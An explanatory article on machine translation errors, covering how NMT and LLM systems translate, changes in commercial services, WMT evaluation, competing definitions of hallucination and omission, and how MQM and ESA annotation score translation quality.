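# Translation errors in language models and commercial systems: hallucinations, omissions, mistranslations and how they change between model generations

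## Which translation systems are being compared, and how do they work?

Machine translation is the use of software to translate text from one language into another. The original text is called the source, and "target" can mean either the language it is translated into or the translation itself. Two kinds of system do most machine translation today. A neural machine translation (NMT) system is a neural network trained only to translate, mainly on pairs of translated sentences. A large language model (LLM) is a general text-predicting model, like those behind ChatGPT, that translates when instructed to. Companies sell both kinds, sometimes under one brand name.

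A competent translator would translate the German sentence *Der Beamte drückte ein Auge zu und ließ uns durch* as "The officer turned a blind eye and let us through." One machine might produce "The official pressed an eye shut and let us through," and another "The officer turned a blind eye and let us through without paying the fine." Any English reader will notice the clumsy phrase "pressed an eye shut" in the first. The second reads well, but the German doesn't mention a fine, and a reader who doesn't know German has no way of noticing.

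Carol Bereuter, a medical translator, told the BBC about an AI translation that rendered the Greek letter μ, the sign for micro, as "milli", which makes the dose a thousand times too high (Colliander, 2026, *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*). She said such errors are much harder to spot now that AI text sounds so natural. Colliander also gives figures from John Zimmerman, whose non-profit translates Wikipedia articles with AI. Across 119 articles and ten language pairs, people changed 27 per cent of the machine's text before publication. Three in four corrections fixed errors that the AI had introduced, and 5 to 6 per cent of the errors changed the meaning. Zimmerman was studying his own organisation's work, though the results are not favourable to it.

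NMT systems and LLMs can each produce both the pressed eye and the fine, and how often they do so has to be measured. But the two work differently, and some errors can occur in only one of them.

### How an NMT system translates

The standard NMT system consists of an encoder connected to a decoder. Software first splits the source text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The encoder passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention recalculates every vector as a weighted mixture of all of them, so the vector for *Auge* ("eye") comes to depend on *drückte* and *zu* elsewhere in the sentence. If training has gone well, the final vectors represent the idiom rather than a literal eye.

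The decoder builds the translation from left to right. At each step it combines the target tokens produced so far with the encoder's vectors, again by attention, and puts out a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system adds a likely token to the output and repeats the step until it reaches a marker for the end of the text. (Many systems keep several half-finished translations going and choose the best at the end, a method named beam search.) With x for the source and y₁, y₂, y₃ for the target tokens, the probability of a whole translation is

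P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

Engineers train the network on very large numbers of sentence pairs, adjusting its weights so that the human translation in each pair becomes more probable. This is a problem for low-resource languages, which have little training text and even fewer translated pairs. One partial solution, which Caswell (2024) explains in *110 new languages are coming to Google Translate*, is a method that lets a model learn to translate into a language without any translated examples. Google used it to add 24 languages to its service in 2022.

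A neural machine translation (NMT) system treats its whole input as text to translate. The user supplies a text and a pair of language codes, and has no separate place to enter a request. The system can mistranslate a question, but it is not trained to answer one, because its training data pairs questions with their translations, not with replies.

### How an LLM translates

A typical LLM is a single network, with no separate encoder, that computes the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. To get a translation, the user writes a prompt containing an instruction ("Translate this sentence into English") followed by the source. The model computes likely next tokens, the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats. The formula for each step, P(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), is close to the one for NMT. But the prompt contains the instruction and the source in one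 sequence of tokens, and nothing in the structure of the network keeps the two apart.

The training differs more. Developers first train an LLM on an enormous amount of general text in many languages, which happens to include some translations. They then train it further on instructions paired with good responses, and usually on people's ratings of its responses. This later training teaches the model to follow prompts, and also gives it the habits of answering questions, adding explanations and declining requests that look harmful.

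Google Cloud's instructions for programmers, *Translate text*, show both designs. A request to the NMT model has separate fields for the source language, the target language and the text. A request to Gemini, Google's general LLM, has one message. It starts with the source language code and the source text, and ends with the target language code and a colon, so that a translation is the most likely continuation. If the source text is a question, an answer is also a fairly likely continuation.

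In February 2026, Google Translate users found that typing "What is your purpose?" alongside a text could make it describe itself instead of translating, according to Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026). This happened only in the new Gemini-based Advanced mode, and apparently only for certain languages. Switching back to the Classic mode fixed the problem.

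A refusal may come from the model itself or from a filter that withholds its output. By default, Google Cloud blocks Gemini responses that its filters give a medium or higher probability of being harmful, so a faithful translation of a violent passage might not appear at all. Chance also plays a larger part. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. At a temperature of 0 it always picks the most probable token, but Google Cloud warns that a small amount of variation remains. The same source text can therefore get a flawed translation on one run and an error-free one on another.

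Some companies now tune LLMs specifically for translation, producing a hybrid of the general LLM and the NMT system. Google's Translation LLM derives from Gemini but takes language codes and text in separate fields, as the NMT model does. Google Cloud describes it as far more likely than other models to rewrite a sentence so that it sounds natural. This helps avoid overly literal translations, but presumably also leaves more room for departures from the source's meaning.

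### What "commercial system" covers

A commercial system is a translation service that a company offers as a product, such as Google Translate, DeepL or Microsoft Translator, whatever model it uses. For several years the term meant almost the same thing as NMT, and researchers could contrast "commercial systems" with "LLMs" without much confusion, but that contrast has been unreliable since the middle of 2024.

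Google Translate began with statistical models in 2006 and moved to neural networks in 2016 (Yao, 2026, *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*). In June 2024, Google credited PaLM 2, an LLM that preceded Gemini, with helping it to add 110 languages. It is unclear whether PaLM 2 translated users' text or only helped to build the model that did. The clearer change came on 12 December 2025, when Google launched Gemini-based text translation in the United States and India, between English and nearly 20 of the roughly 250 languages that the service covers (Yao, 2025, *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*). In an earlier, narrower trial, some iPhone users could choose between "Fast" and "Advanced" translation, with Advanced working only between English and French or Spanish (Engadget, *Google Translate now offers Gemini-assisted translations*).

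Elsewhere the older model stayed in place for most of 2026. *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】* (石井, 2026), a post on a Japanese technology blog, reports that the Gemini version reached the Android app in Japan in mid-September, with a setting to return to Classic. There was no sign of it in the web and iPhone versions there. For programmers who connect to Google's service directly through Google Cloud, the NMT model is the default, and customers have to request the Translation LLM by name.

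DeepL adopted an LLM earlier and has since withdrawn its older model, Classic, from all its platforms. Its first LLM launched in July 2024 and handled only English, Japanese, German and Simplified Chinese (Fortune, 2024). Paying customers could switch between it and Classic, and DeepL attributed the LLM's quality to more than seven years of the company's own translation data. By April 2025 the LLM covered every language that Classic did, according to DeepL's account of Classic's retirement. Programmers who sent text without choosing a model type still got Classic until DeepL moved them to the LLM in stages between 27 May and 15 June 2026.

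Microsoft's translation service uses NMT by default and offers LLMs as an option. Doss (2025), in *Announcing a new Azure AI Translator API (Public Preview)*, introduced a version of the service for programmers that lets them choose NMT, GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini for each request. A single request can also use an LLM to translate a sentence into Spanish and the NMT model to translate it into German. Doss recommends the LLMs for document translation and for work that a person will review, and the NMT models for real-time use, where speed matters and a single predictable translation is an advantage. The full release followed in June 2026, according to Microsoft's release notes. NMT is still the default in that release, and Microsoft (2026) names GPT-5.4 as an example of the available LLMs.

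Machine Translate's *The machine translation newsletter* (2026) lists a dedicated translation page for ChatGPT among recent launches, so an LLM company now also has something that looks very like a commercial translation service.

In a study, "Google Translate" therefore refers to a product at a particular date, not a fixed kind of model. If three researchers had tested it on English to Spanish in January 2026, all three might have written "Google Translate" in their papers while testing different models. The one using the website in Chicago could have been testing Gemini, the one using the website in Tokyo would have been testing the Classic model, and the one using the programmers' service with default settings would have been testing Google's NMT model. Two studies of DeepL from 2025 would also have tested different models if one used the website's newer model and the other used the default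 model in the programmers' service. Studies from before mid-2024 are easier to interpret because their commercial systems were almost certainly NMT systems, but those products have since changed or gone.

### What WMT compares

Many of the comparisons between these systems come from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. In its General MT task, the organisers release texts that nobody has translated before, research teams and companies submit their systems' translations, and human evaluation decides the ranking. WMT (2026) has a constrained track, for models of under 20 billion parameters whose makers publish the weights, and an unconstrained track. The organisers also collect translations themselves from online services and well-known LLMs, which they scheduled for 18 June to 2 July in 2026. DeepL's switch away from Classic was due to finish on 15 June, so translations collected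 a month earlier could have come from a different model under the same name.

WMT hides the identities of the commercial translation services it evaluates. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2025) lists GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by name, but lists three services only as ONLINE-B, ONLINE-G and ONLINE-W, with no provider or size. The letters don't reliably identify the companies, and the list doesn't show whether each service was running NMT or an LLM that summer. The services also performed differently. On English to Egyptian Arabic, automatic scores placed ONLINE-B between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, and ONLINE-G near the bottom.

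Human judges did not evaluate every service either, because the 2025 budget covered about 18 systems per language pair. The organisers chose these using automatic scores, giving priority to constrained systems. ONLINE-B was chosen for Egyptian Arabic, but neither ONLINE-B nor ONLINE-W was chosen for Czech. For 2026 the organisers promised human evaluation of practically every submission.

The results of the named LLMs also depend on how they were run. Kocmi and colleagues gave every LLM the same kind of instruction with no example translations, and noted that this may have hurt models such as EuroLLM, which were tuned to expect particular wording. They first asked for a translation of the whole document. If the output had the wrong number of paragraphs or ran past the length limit, they had the LLM translate the document again one paragraph at a time. One model's score can therefore combine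 whole-document and paragraph-by-paragraph translations. The difference matters because the German *sie* can mean "she", "her", "they" or "them", and the sentence that settles it may be a paragraph back. They also used different settings for reasoning, the intermediate text that some LLMs generate before the answer. They switched it off for Qwen3 and set no limit on it for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which then produced 6.6 times as many output tokens.

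The 2026 rules favour LLMs even more. Each text comes with instructions, such as to use a formal voice or a given list of terms, and failing to follow them counts as a translation error. A plain NMT system can't take most such instructions as input, so it can follow them only by chance. Automatic scores are also less reliable for low-resource languages, so for Bhojpuri and Maasai, the two lowest-resource languages in the 2025 test, Kocmi and colleagues instead used a simple measure of overlap with a human translation, though they note that it agrees poorly with human judgement.

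Model generations are successive releases within one developer's family, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5. When customers choose an LLM by name, a study can record which one it used. The version is harder to identify in commercial services. DeepL replaced the model behind its "quality" setting in April 2025, November 2025 and March 2026, and reserves the right to "quietly change" it again. In its programmers' guide, DeepL asks customers to state a goal, speed or quality, and chooses the model itself. The reply to each request indicates which type of model produced the translation, but researchers have little except the test date to identify the release.

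## What counts as a hallucination, an omission or a mistranslation?

Two researchers can test the same model on the same texts and report different error rates because they define "hallucination" or "omission" differently. Many detailed error counts use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which annotators assign each translation error a category and a severity. MQM has no category called hallucination, a term from neural network research whose meaning has shifted several times since 2018. One recent definition covers errors that an MQM annotator would label as untranslated text or as an addition.

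### Accuracy errors in MQM

The definitions below follow a 2018 draft from the *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group*. W3C, the web standards body, hosts the group but has not adopted the MQM list as a standard. The list contains more than 100 error types, including spelling, style and page layout. The types relevant here belong to a group called accuracy, which covers errors that an annotator can find only by comparing the translation with the source.

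Each translation in the table contains one error. The source is an invented German sentence, *Frau Keller gab dem Jungen am Abend zwei Tabletten gegen das Fieber*. Word for word, it means "Ms Keller gave the boy in the evening two tablets against the fever", and a good English translation is "In the evening, Ms Keller gave the boy two tablets for his fever."

| Category | Definition | Faulty translation |
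|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | The translation gives the source content the wrong meaning | In the evening, Ms Keller gave the boy two tablets for his cough. |
| Omission | Source content is missing | Ms Keller gave the boy two tablets for his fever. |
| Addition | The translation has content that is not in the source | In the evening, Ms Keller gave the boy two tablets for his fever and a glass of water. |
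| Untranslated text | Source text that needed translating remains as it was | In the evening, Ms Keller gave the boy zwei Tabletten for his fever. |
| Overtranslation | The translation is more specific than the source | In the evening, Ms Keller gave the boy two aspirin tablets for his fever. |
| Undertranslation | The translation is less specific than the source | In the evening, Ms Keller gave the boy some medicine for his fever. |
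| Wrong language | (no such type in the accuracy group) | 's Avonds gaf mevrouw Keller de jongen twee tabletten tegen zijn koorts. (Dutch) |

Translating the German idiom for turning a blind eye as "pressed an eye shut" is a mistranslation, of the subtype W3C calls "overly literal". The unpaid fine in the other version of that sentence is an addition.

The boundaries between these categories are less clear than they appear in the table. One of W3C's examples of a mistranslation is a warning not to give a medicine in doses above 200 mg, translated without the word "not". An annotator could reasonably call this an omission. W3C presumably calls it a mistranslation because the reader now has the opposite instruction, not just less information. Overtranslation is also hard to classify. Translating *zwei Tabletten* as "two aspirin tablets" makes the phrase more specific, but it also adds a word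 with no basis in the source. The W3C draft lists overtranslation as a direct subtype of accuracy in its entry for accuracy, but places it under mistranslation in its entry for overtranslation.

Wrong-language output is even harder to classify. The Dutch sentence is a faithful translation, so "mistranslation" doesn't quite fit, and neither does "untranslated", because the German is gone. A study of Arabic suggests that annotators use "mistranslation" anyway. Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026), in *LQM*, collected 6,113 errors that six LLMs made when translating between English and seven Arabic dialects. Under MQM, 3,673 (60 per cent) were mistranslations. The researchers then sorted the same errors into their own categories. In 904 cases the model had used Modern Standard Arabic instead of the dialect, and in 539 it had used the wrong dialect. The new scheme subdivides additions and grammar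 errors, but every other MQM label except mistranslation kept its count, so these 1,443 errors must have come from the mistranslations. The MQM totals therefore don't show that about two in five "mistranslations" were in the wrong variety of Arabic.

### The RATE categories

Magdy and colleagues wanted finer categories than MQM offers, while Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, wanted coarser ones. They count 36 subcategories in the core version of MQM and about 200 in the full one, and complain that some overlap, such as "date format" and "date/time". MQM also has no category for needless repetition of a meaning, a common fault in Russian and French, and it counts an unjustified euphemism as a mistranslation when most people would call it a matter of style. Popov and colleagues worry that annotators end up choosing labels arbitrarily,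 so that two people who notice the same error record it differently.

Their replacement, RATE, has ten categories, plus "other" for rare cases. Four concern meaning: mistranslation, undertranslation, overtranslation and omission. The rest are grammar, fluency, style, inconsistency, named entities (names of people, places and companies) and "do not translate", which covers text that should have been left unchanged, such as web addresses.

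Popov and colleagues give reasons for most of the changes. MQM has a separate group for terminology, but they think a wrong technical term is a mistranslation if it distorts the meaning and belongs in another category if it doesn't. They also found it difficult to get annotators to agree on what a "term" is. They put untranslated text under undertranslation because both lose part of the meaning, and by the same reasoning they put additions under overtranslation. Omission also loses meaning, but they kept it separate because readers can't tell that anything is missing when a phrase like "in the evening" is left out. By contrast, a reader who finds *zwei Tabletten* in an English sentence knows that something is wrong, and one who reads "some medicine" still learns part of what the source says.

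This is a good reason to keep omission separate, but it is also a reason not to merge additions with overtranslations, because a reader can't detect an invented sentence either. Under RATE, an invented sentence gets the same label as "aspirin", so a RATE total for overtranslation can't show how much text a system made up. Most errors also still fell into one category, even with RATE's smaller set. When professional translators applied RATE to English–Russian translations, they found an average of 1.56 meaning errors per paragraph, of which 1.16 were mistranslations and 0.17 omissions.

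### Hallucination in NMT research, 2018 to 2022

*Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) gave the field its first definition of hallucination, using the word for translations "completely untethered from the source material". Later papers cite it under the name of another co-author, Katherine Lee. To produce hallucinations, the researchers inserted a stray word into a sentence that an NMT system had translated well, then had the system translate it again. They counted the new version as a hallucination if it had almost nothing in common with a correct translation (a word-overlap score of about 1 per cent or less). With *und* ("and") in front of *Frau Keller*, for example, a fragile system might produce a sentence about a hotel instead of one about tablets and fever.

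Adding stray words to a sentence tests how easily a system breaks. The number of hallucinations depends on how many stray words the researchers try and where they put them, and it doesn't measure how often the system gets clean sentences wrong.

*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) divides hallucinations into two groups. A hallucination under perturbation appears after the source has been altered. A natural hallucination is a severely inadequate translation of an ordinary, unaltered source, and it can be detached or oscillatory. A detached output is unrelated to the source but may read fluently. For a German sentence about carrying out checks more rigorously, one model wrote that "blood alone moves the wheel of history". An oscillatory output repeats itself. A short sentence about the production of 30 million pizzas became a rambling one in which the United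 States "has been" in one position after another. The researchers had trained most of their models on data with deliberately mismatched sentence pairs, so these examples are more extreme than a normal system's output.

The 2021 scheme also leaves out translations that are much too short and copies of the source text, both of which the 2018 work included. Returning the German sentence about Ms Keller unchanged would be a hallucination under the 2018 definition but not under the 2021 one.

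Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, counted an output as a hallucination only if it was detached from the source. They had professional translators label 3,415 outputs of a German–English NMT system, chosen because automatic checks suggested that many were bad, and the translators found 294 hallucinations. Of these, 86 were oscillatory, such as "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." Another 118 were fully detached. For example, a sentence about opening the windows of a room and enjoying the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful." The remaining 90 were strongly detached, meaning that they were mostly invented but kept some connection to the source. For instance, a complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became a description of a centrally located Stockholm hotel.

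Earlier researchers had assumed that a fluent hallucination has no relation to the source. That stricter rule would have excluded the 90 strongly detached outputs that Guerreiro and colleagues counted, 43 per cent of their fluent hallucinations. The automatic rules from earlier work would have missed many more. Guerreiro and colleagues applied a 1 per cent overlap threshold to the full set of 1.3 million translations from which they drew their sample, and it flagged two.

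They didn't count incomplete translations or wrong names as hallucinations. A wrong name can be a serious error, but in their view it is a failed attempt to translate part of the source, whereas a hallucinating system has stopped translating. Their evidence for this distinction comes from COMET-QE, a program that estimates the quality of a translation without comparing it with a human one. COMET-QE was good at finding ordinary errors, but it found fewer than half as many hallucinations as simple measures of the translation system's own confidence. The two kinds of error therefore behave differently on the whole, although this can't settle how to classify an individual borderline output.

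### Wu and colleagues' definition for LLMs

All of this work dealt with NMT systems. An LLM also has an instruction to follow, so *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines an LLM translation hallucination as any output that departs from the explicit or implicit constraints of the instruction and the source. It divides these hallucinations into two classes, each with two types.

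Instruction detachment is a failure to do the task the user set. One type is untranslated content, where the output repeats or paraphrases the source without translating it. For example, a model asked to translate an informal English message into Chinese instead tidied up the English, expanding "tbh" to "Honestly". The other type is incorrect language, where the output is in neither the source language nor the requested one. For example, a model asked to translate a heading about small arms into Japanese translated it into Chinese.

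Source detachment is a failure to stick to the source's content, either through repetition or extraneous addition. Repetition is much the same as the older oscillatory type. In one example, a model translated a sentence about a hotel correctly and then printed a single Chinese character over and over. In extraneous addition, the model continues the source, elaborates on it or speculates about it. One English sentence was about getting a Sky Q Mini Box (a television receiver) for upstairs, and the Chinese translation added that the speaker had bought it on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site.

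Wu and colleagues use "hallucination" only for significant information with no basis in the source, which excludes minor additions. The Tmall example shows that a few invented characters can meet this definition even when the rest of the sentence is correct.

The definition also covers more than the four types do. Read literally, it would count a wrong verb tense as a hallucination, because that too departs from the source. But none of the types covers omissions or ordinary mistranslations, and none clearly covers a fluent sentence unrelated to the source, which was the standard hallucination in the earlier work. The closest is "extraneous addition", although a sentence about friendly hotel staff does not really continue or elaborate on a sentence about tablets. Copies of the source, which the 2021 scheme excluded, count as hallucinations again.

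### One output under three schemes

Suppose a German sentence says only that Ms Keller gave the boy two tablets for his fever in the evening, and a system translates it as "In the evening, Ms Keller gave the boy two tablets for his fever, and by morning he was well again." An MQM annotator would mark the last seven words as an addition and the rest as correct. Guerreiro and colleagues look for outputs that are at least largely unrelated to the source. This output translates the whole German sentence, so under their scheme it has an ordinary translation error. Wu and colleagues would call it a hallucination, because they count an invented continuation of the source, such as the boy's recovery, as an extraneous addition.

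Other outputs for the same German sentence shift in the same way:

| Output | MQM | Guerreiro and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plus "and by morning he was well again" | Addition | Ordinary error | Hallucination |
| The German sentence, unchanged | Untranslated text | Ordinary error | Hallucination |
| A correct Dutch translation | No accuracy type | Ordinary error | Hallucination |
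| "The staff were very friendly and helpful." | Mistranslation, or an omission and an addition | Hallucination | Hallucination, though none of the four types fits well |
| "Ms Keller gave the boy." | Omission | Ordinary error | None of the four types |

Suppose a system translates 1,000 sentences and makes ten errors: two outputs are completely unrelated to the source, three are in Dutch instead of the target language, and five have invented endings. Its hallucination rate is 0.2 per cent under the 2022 scheme and 1 per cent under the 2025 one, while MQM gives no hallucination rate. The gap between the two schemes may be much larger for some LLMs, because wrong-language output alone made up 69.2 per cent of the hallucinations that Wu and colleagues collected from GPT-4o mini. A high rate reported for an LLM and a low rate reported for an NMT system may therefore cover different types of error,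 and readers need the counts for each type to compare them.

Two papers can use the same word for different cases. Magdy and colleagues split MQM's 453 additions into 263 additions and 190 hallucinations. One of their hallucinations is an Arabic phrase about a large delay or debt that a model translated as "your sister is very spoiled". Guerreiro and colleagues would probably have called that a failed attempt to translate one phrase, much like a wrong name, rather than a hallucination. Overgeneration, meaning any text that an LLM produces beyond the translation itself, can be an invented sentence or a harmless note about word choice, and none of the three schemes was designed to handle such notes.

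### Wrong names, clarifications and justified omissions

*Keller* is a common German surname that also means "cellar", so a system could write "Ms Cellar". It could also misspell the name as "Ms Koller" or replace it with "Ms Schmidt". In MQM, W3C lists errors in names as a kind of mistranslation. RATE puts them in a category outside the four that concern meaning, on the principle that a misspelled name usually does little harm if the reader can still recognise it. WMT's guidelines for marking critical errors, *Critical error categories and examples*, apply a similar test. A translation makes a critical error if it deletes a name, replaces it with another name or a common word, or adds one that isn't in the source, but not if it translates the name imperfectly and readers can still tell who it is. "Ms Koller" would probably not be a critical error, while "Ms Cellar" and "Ms Schmidt" would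 be.

This seems a better guide to the harm done than whether a wrong name counts as a hallucination. But the two questions are separate, and a system that writes "Ms Schmidt" may well have invented the name in the same way other systems invent a sentence. Guerreiro and colleagues' rule treats "Ms Schmidt" as an ordinary error because it appears where a name belongs. If the system had written "Ms Keller and Dr Schmidt", the extra doctor would be an addition in MQM and a plausible extraneous addition for Wu and colleagues.

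A clarification adds content on purpose. A translator might write "Ms Keller, the school nurse, gave the boy two tablets" if the source text mentions her job three pages earlier and the English reader will see only this passage. An annotator who sees only the German sentence would mark "the school nurse" as an addition. According to W3C's *MQM Terminology*, an accurate translation has nothing added, deleted or changed, "allowing for any differences authorized by translation specifications", so whether an addition is an error depends on what the client asked for. W3C gives the example of a British car manual translated for American readers, where the translator has to swap left and right because the steering wheel is on the other side. Similarly, whether an explanatory note is an error in WMT's 2026 test could depend on the instructions that come with the text.

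Some extra detail is unavoidable. Translating "brother" into Japanese, for example, normally means choosing between a word for an older brother and a word for a younger one. Under W3C's draft, annotators should not count an overtranslation as an error when differences between the languages make it necessary. But if the source doesn't indicate whether the brother is older or younger, the system has to guess, and a wrong guess gives the reader false information.

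Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) studied DeepL's translations of English test questions in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*. One question had "terrestrial plants" where it should have had "terrestrial planets", and DeepL's German version kept the plants. They don't count this as a translation error, because the mistake was in the English, and they don't count it as an error when a translation quietly corrects an oddity in the source. Annotators don't always follow these rules. About 8 per cent of the error passages that professional translators marked were linked to odd English in the source.

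Omissions can be deliberate too. In one example from Popov and colleagues, an English passage repeats the phrase "gene-environment interaction" in consecutive sentences, and the Russian translation leaves out the second mention. They tell annotators not to mark this, since the repetition adds no information and would sound clumsy in Russian. In another example the translation has "more" for "much more", which they treat as a real but slight omission. Both decisions follow the principle that a translation needs the optimal amount of detail, which may be less than the maximum. The principle is sensible, but annotators still have to judge how much detail is optimal.

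The difficulty is greater in languages that routinely leave out words that English requires. A natural Japanese version of "She took the tablets" may have no word for "she", because the context makes it clear. *Data-driven Asian Adapted MQM Typology and Automation in Translation Quality Workflows* identifies omission as an ambiguous category for East Asian languages and attributes this to the lack of detailed guidance in MQM. Without a rule for such cases, one annotator may mark every missing pronoun as an omission while another marks none, giving the same translation very different omission counts.

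## How do human annotators mark and score translation errors?

Much of the current practice at WMT goes back to a large MQM study at Google, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021). Professional translators re-examined news translations from WMT's 2020 competition, from English into German and from Chinese into English. The study included ten translations of each text, seven or eight by machines and the rest by people.

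### An MQM session

Six translators worked on each language pair, all native speakers of the target language with earlier experience of MQM. The test sets had 1,418 English segments and 2,000 Chinese segments (a segment is one or more sentences that the annotator judges as a unit), and three of the six translators annotated each segment. Each annotator judged all ten translations of a document they received, without knowing which system or person had produced them and in an order that differed between annotators. In total, each annotator judged about 7,000 translated segments for German or 10,000 for Chinese.

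The annotator sees each source segment and its translation within the whole document, reads in the normal order, and can go back to change earlier marks. A translation can be correct on its own but wrong in context. *Sie ging in Konkurs* can mean "She went bankrupt", but after a sentence about a company it means "It went bankrupt", and the annotator should mark "she" as wrong. The annotator should also accept a translation that looks doubtful in isolation if the document supports it.

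The annotator highlights the faulty words, then picks an error category and a severity. Freitag and colleagues used five main groups: accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and locale convention (the local format for dates, addresses and so on). The accuracy group consists of addition, omission, mistranslation and untranslated text. An omission leaves nothing to highlight in the translation, so the annotator highlights the omitted words in the source.

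Annotators mark errors as finely as they can, so two mistranslated words in one sentence count as two errors. If a single stretch of text has several errors, they record only the most severe. If the errors are equally severe, they choose whichever category comes first in the list, which starts with accuracy. They therefore usually count a phrase that is both mistranslated and ungrammatical as an accuracy error.

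Annotators record at most five errors per segment, choosing the worst five if there are more. If the translation is unrelated to the source, or too garbled for them to separate the errors, they mark the whole segment with one error called non-translation. The number of non-translations is the closest thing to a hallucination count in MQM data, but it includes gibberish as well as fluent sentences unrelated to the source, and it leaves out invented endings, which annotators mark as additions.

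Annotators mark each error as major, minor or neutral. A major error could confuse or mislead the reader, because it changes the meaning significantly or appears somewhere prominent. A minor error is a noticeable flaw that leaves the meaning intact. Neutral marks are for the annotator's personal preferences and don't affect the score. Many versions of MQM also have a critical level for especially harmful errors, but Freitag and colleagues dropped it because what counts as critical depends on how people will use the text. Dropping it is reasonable for news, but in a medical text it means that translating "micro" as "milli" in a dose gets the same severity as any other major mistranslation.

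### How the marks become a score

Each mark carries a penalty:

| Mark | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Non-translation | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral mark | 0 |

For a segment with M major errors, m minor errors and p minor punctuation errors, the formula is

penalty = 5M + m + 0.1p

A non-translation gets 25, the same as five major errors, which is the worst possible score. Researchers average the annotators' penalties for each segment to get its score, then average the segment scores to get the system's score. A lower score is better.

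The MQM standard recommends a weight of 10 for major errors. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 and resampled their data to see how stable the ranking of systems was under each one. They chose a weight of 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart. This doesn't mean that readers find a major error five times as harmful as a minor one. Punctuation made up 20 per cent of the errors that annotators marked in the German translations but, because of its low weight, less than 2 per cent of the machine systems' penalty points.

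Suppose two systems translate a short German note about a school trip. A good English translation of its four segments is: "In the evening, Ms Keller gave the boy two tablets for his fever. She rang his parents because the fever had not gone down. By breakfast he felt better. The bus left at nine, and nobody was missing."

| Segment | System A | Penalty | System B | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
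| 1 | Correct | 0 | "… two tablets for his cough." (mistranslation, major) | 5 |
| 2 | "She rang his parents." (omission, major) | 5 | Correct | 0 |
| 3 | "By breakfast it went better for him." (awkward style, minor) | 1 | "By breakfast he felt better ." (punctuation, minor) | 0.1 |
| 4 | "The bus left at nine , and nobody was missing." (punctuation, minor) | 0.1 | "The bus left at nine, and nobody were missing." (grammar, minor) | 1 |
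| Total | | 6.1 | | 6.1 |

Both systems score 6.1 ÷ 4 = 1.525. System A dropped a whole clause and system B got one word wrong, but each error adds 5 points because the formula doesn't include the length of the highlighted text. The score therefore doesn't show which of these errors to expect, which someone choosing a system for medical notes would want to know.

The result also depends heavily on severity. An annotator could reasonably mark the missing reason for the phone call as a minor omission, which would make system A's total 2.1 and its score 0.525, about a third of system B's. If two annotators called it major and one called it minor, the segment would score (5 + 5 + 1) ÷ 3 = 3.67.

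If system B translated the sentence about the bus as "The staff were very friendly and helpful", annotators would mark a non-translation, and the system's total would rise to 5 + 0 + 0.1 + 25 = 30.1, or 7.525 per segment. If it instead translated the sentence correctly but added "and arrived an hour late", they would mark a major addition, which scores 5 points, the same as "cough". Wu and colleagues would call both outputs hallucinations, although the first adds 25 points and the second adds 5.

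Real systems with similar scores can also differ in their errors. In the 2020 data, the English–German systems from the phone maker OPPO and from eTranslation, the European Commission's service, scored 2.25 and 2.33. eTranslation lost nearly twice as many points to omissions (0.120 per segment against 0.063), while OPPO lost slightly more to grammar. Human translations into German lost more points to additions than machine translations did (0.067 per segment against 0.025), although they were much better overall. Freitag and colleagues suggest that translators sometimes add words to make a text read well.

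### Error Span Annotation

MQM is slow and needs trained annotators, who are expensive and may not be available for many low-resource languages. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a simpler procedure, ESA, which keeps the highlighting and the two severities but drops the error categories.

An ESA annotator reads the translation in its document, highlights each error and marks it as minor or major. Highlights don't have to be exact. If source content is missing, the annotator marks the [MISSING] tag that follows every translation. The annotator then scores the whole segment on a slider from 0 to 100. A score of 0 means that nearly all the meaning is lost, 33 that some of it is preserved, 66 that most of it is, and 100 that the translation is perfect.

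In ESA, annotators choose the score themselves instead of using a formula. Kocmi and colleagues point out that MQM penalties grow with the length of the text. A paragraph with two major errors gets 10 penalty points, and the same paragraph printed twice gets 20, although the translation is no worse. A single mistake can also be counted as two errors. German uses different verbs for entering a place and entering data, and the two verbs take different auxiliaries, so a system that misreads "I've entered" gets two words wrong. Annotators can take this into account when choosing a score. Marking the errors first is meant to make that choice less arbitrary.

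The annotators' scores were nevertheless fairly close to the formula's. Kocmi and colleagues found that a ratio of 1 to 4.8 between the penalties for minor and major errors best predicted the slider scores, almost the same as the 1 to 5 that Freitag and colleagues had chosen to get stable rankings.

Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on English–German translations from WMT's 2023 competition, produced by 12 machine systems and one human. The median time per paragraph was 38 seconds with MQM and 29 with ESA, a saving of 23 per cent. Averaging each annotator's median instead gave a saving of 32 per cent. The MQM specialists also earned twice the hourly wage, so an MQM paragraph was between 2.6 and 2.9 times as expensive. ESA ranked the systems as well as the new MQM run did, with each ordering 94.9 per cent of system pairs the same way as an earlier, more thorough MQM annotation of the same texts.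 They tested only one language pair, though they doubt that others would differ much.

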